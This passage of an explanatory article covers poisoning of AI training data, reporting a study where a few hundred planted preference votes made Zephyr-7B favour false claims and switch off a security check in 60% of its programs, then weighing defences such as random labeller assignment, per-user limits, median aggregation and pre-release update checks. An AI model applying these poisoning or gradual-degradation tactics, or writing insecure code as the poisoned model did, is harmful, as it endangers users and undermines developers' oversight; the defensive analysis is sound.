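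Hillel and colleagues trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 votes, of which 200 were the attacker's. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in Africa. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose such false claims 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The rate for false financial headlines rose from 34% to 81%. With only 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the figure was still 73%, so the number of bad votes mattered more than their share, as in the 250-document study.

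The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Even with 2,000 poisoned votes among 5,000, it reverted to true answers about the invented animal and the headlines. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. After 200 poisoned votes, the model switched off a security check in 60% of its programs, probably because it could already write such code and the votes only had to make it do so more often.

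Hillel and colleagues also describe their results with a second training method, DPO, as comparable. Their figures look far weaker, at 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in written answers. They didn't test a commercial service, and companies may filter votes before training on them. The attack seems most worrying for habits the model already has, such as writing careless code.

### Several labels for each item

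Activation clustering and similar detectors search the training data for odd examples. A service that knows who supplied each example can also check the contributors. The most common precaution is to have several people label each item and use the majority label. If each labeller is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three labellers is right about 97% of the time.

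This fails if two of the three accounts work together. Suppose the accounts all label the same ten messages, and the last two are spam for the attacker's shop.

| Account | Messages 1–8 | Messages 9 and 10 | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | Correct | "Spam" | 8 of 10 |
| B (colluding) | Correct | "Not spam" | 10 of 10 |
| C (colluding) | Correct | "Not spam" | 10 of 10 |
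| Majority | Correct | "Not spam" | |

The two colluding accounts decide both labels that matter to them. A reputation system based on agreement would then make things worse, because it would give them perfect scores and lower the honest account's score.

Assigning labellers to items at random helps a lot. If an attacker runs 20 of 1,000 accounts and each item goes to three random ones, the attacker's accounts form a majority on about 113 items in 100,000. With five labels per item, that falls to about seven in 100,000, but labelling costs two thirds more. The protection disappears if workers choose their own tasks, since the attacker's accounts can choose the same ones.

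Majority verdicts can depend on which raters are included, even when nobody is attacking. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed raters who often gave inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). A filter meant to remove bad contributors can therefore change what the model learns, and honest disagreement makes an attacker somewhat harder to detect.

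### Reputation and limits on contributors

A service can measure reputation by mixing in test items whose correct labels it already knows. This catches careless workers and anyone who lies often, but accounts B and C would pass unless a test item happened to advertise the attacker's shop.

Some developers have chosen to do little filtering. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic didn't filter raters by agreement in its 2022 work on training from human preferences, and banned only a few for very poor work. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. This is reasonable when mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel out, but not when people make the same mistake on purpose.

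Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report from the same user less weight. If a user's nth report counts 1/n, a thousand reports from one account count as about 7.5. A thousand accounts with one report each still count as 1,000, so attackers have a reason to buy accounts. Bursztein says rate limits across the industry are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. With a limit of five votes per user, the coin-flip attack would need 20 accounts to cast 100 poisoned votes, which would inconvenience an attacker but hardly stop one.

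Robust aggregation replaces an average with a figure that a few extreme values can't move far. Suppose five customers rate an app 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, and two fake accounts each rate it 1. The average falls from 4.4 to 3.4, but the median, or middle value, stays at 4. With six fake accounts, the median falls to 1. An honest minority, such as the few customers whose phones crash because of the app, also has little effect on the median.

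### Checking an update before release

Holding new data back for a few days gives the service time to notice a burst of new accounts or identical reports. It also slows the attacker's feedback, which Graham-Cumming's successful attack depended on. Bursztein advises services to reveal as little as possible, as late as possible, to anyone probing them. But the delay also means the filter learns about new spam later, which is a problem because spammers change their messages constantly.

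Before an update goes live, the service can run it alongside the old version on the same traffic and compare the results. It can also keep a trusted set of attacks and normal content that every update must classify correctly. The set needs both. Graham-Cumming's one-word messages made his filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail, so a test on legitimate mail alone would have shown an improvement while more spam got through.

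An attacker can avoid having an update rejected by spreading the damage over several updates. If a company accepts any update that loses less than half a point of accuracy, an attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.3 points each time can remove three points in ten updates. Comparing each update with a fixed older version as well as the latest one prevents this, although ordinary changes in the mail will eventually make the old version a poor standard. Neither comparison reveals a backdoor unless the trusted set contains its trigger.
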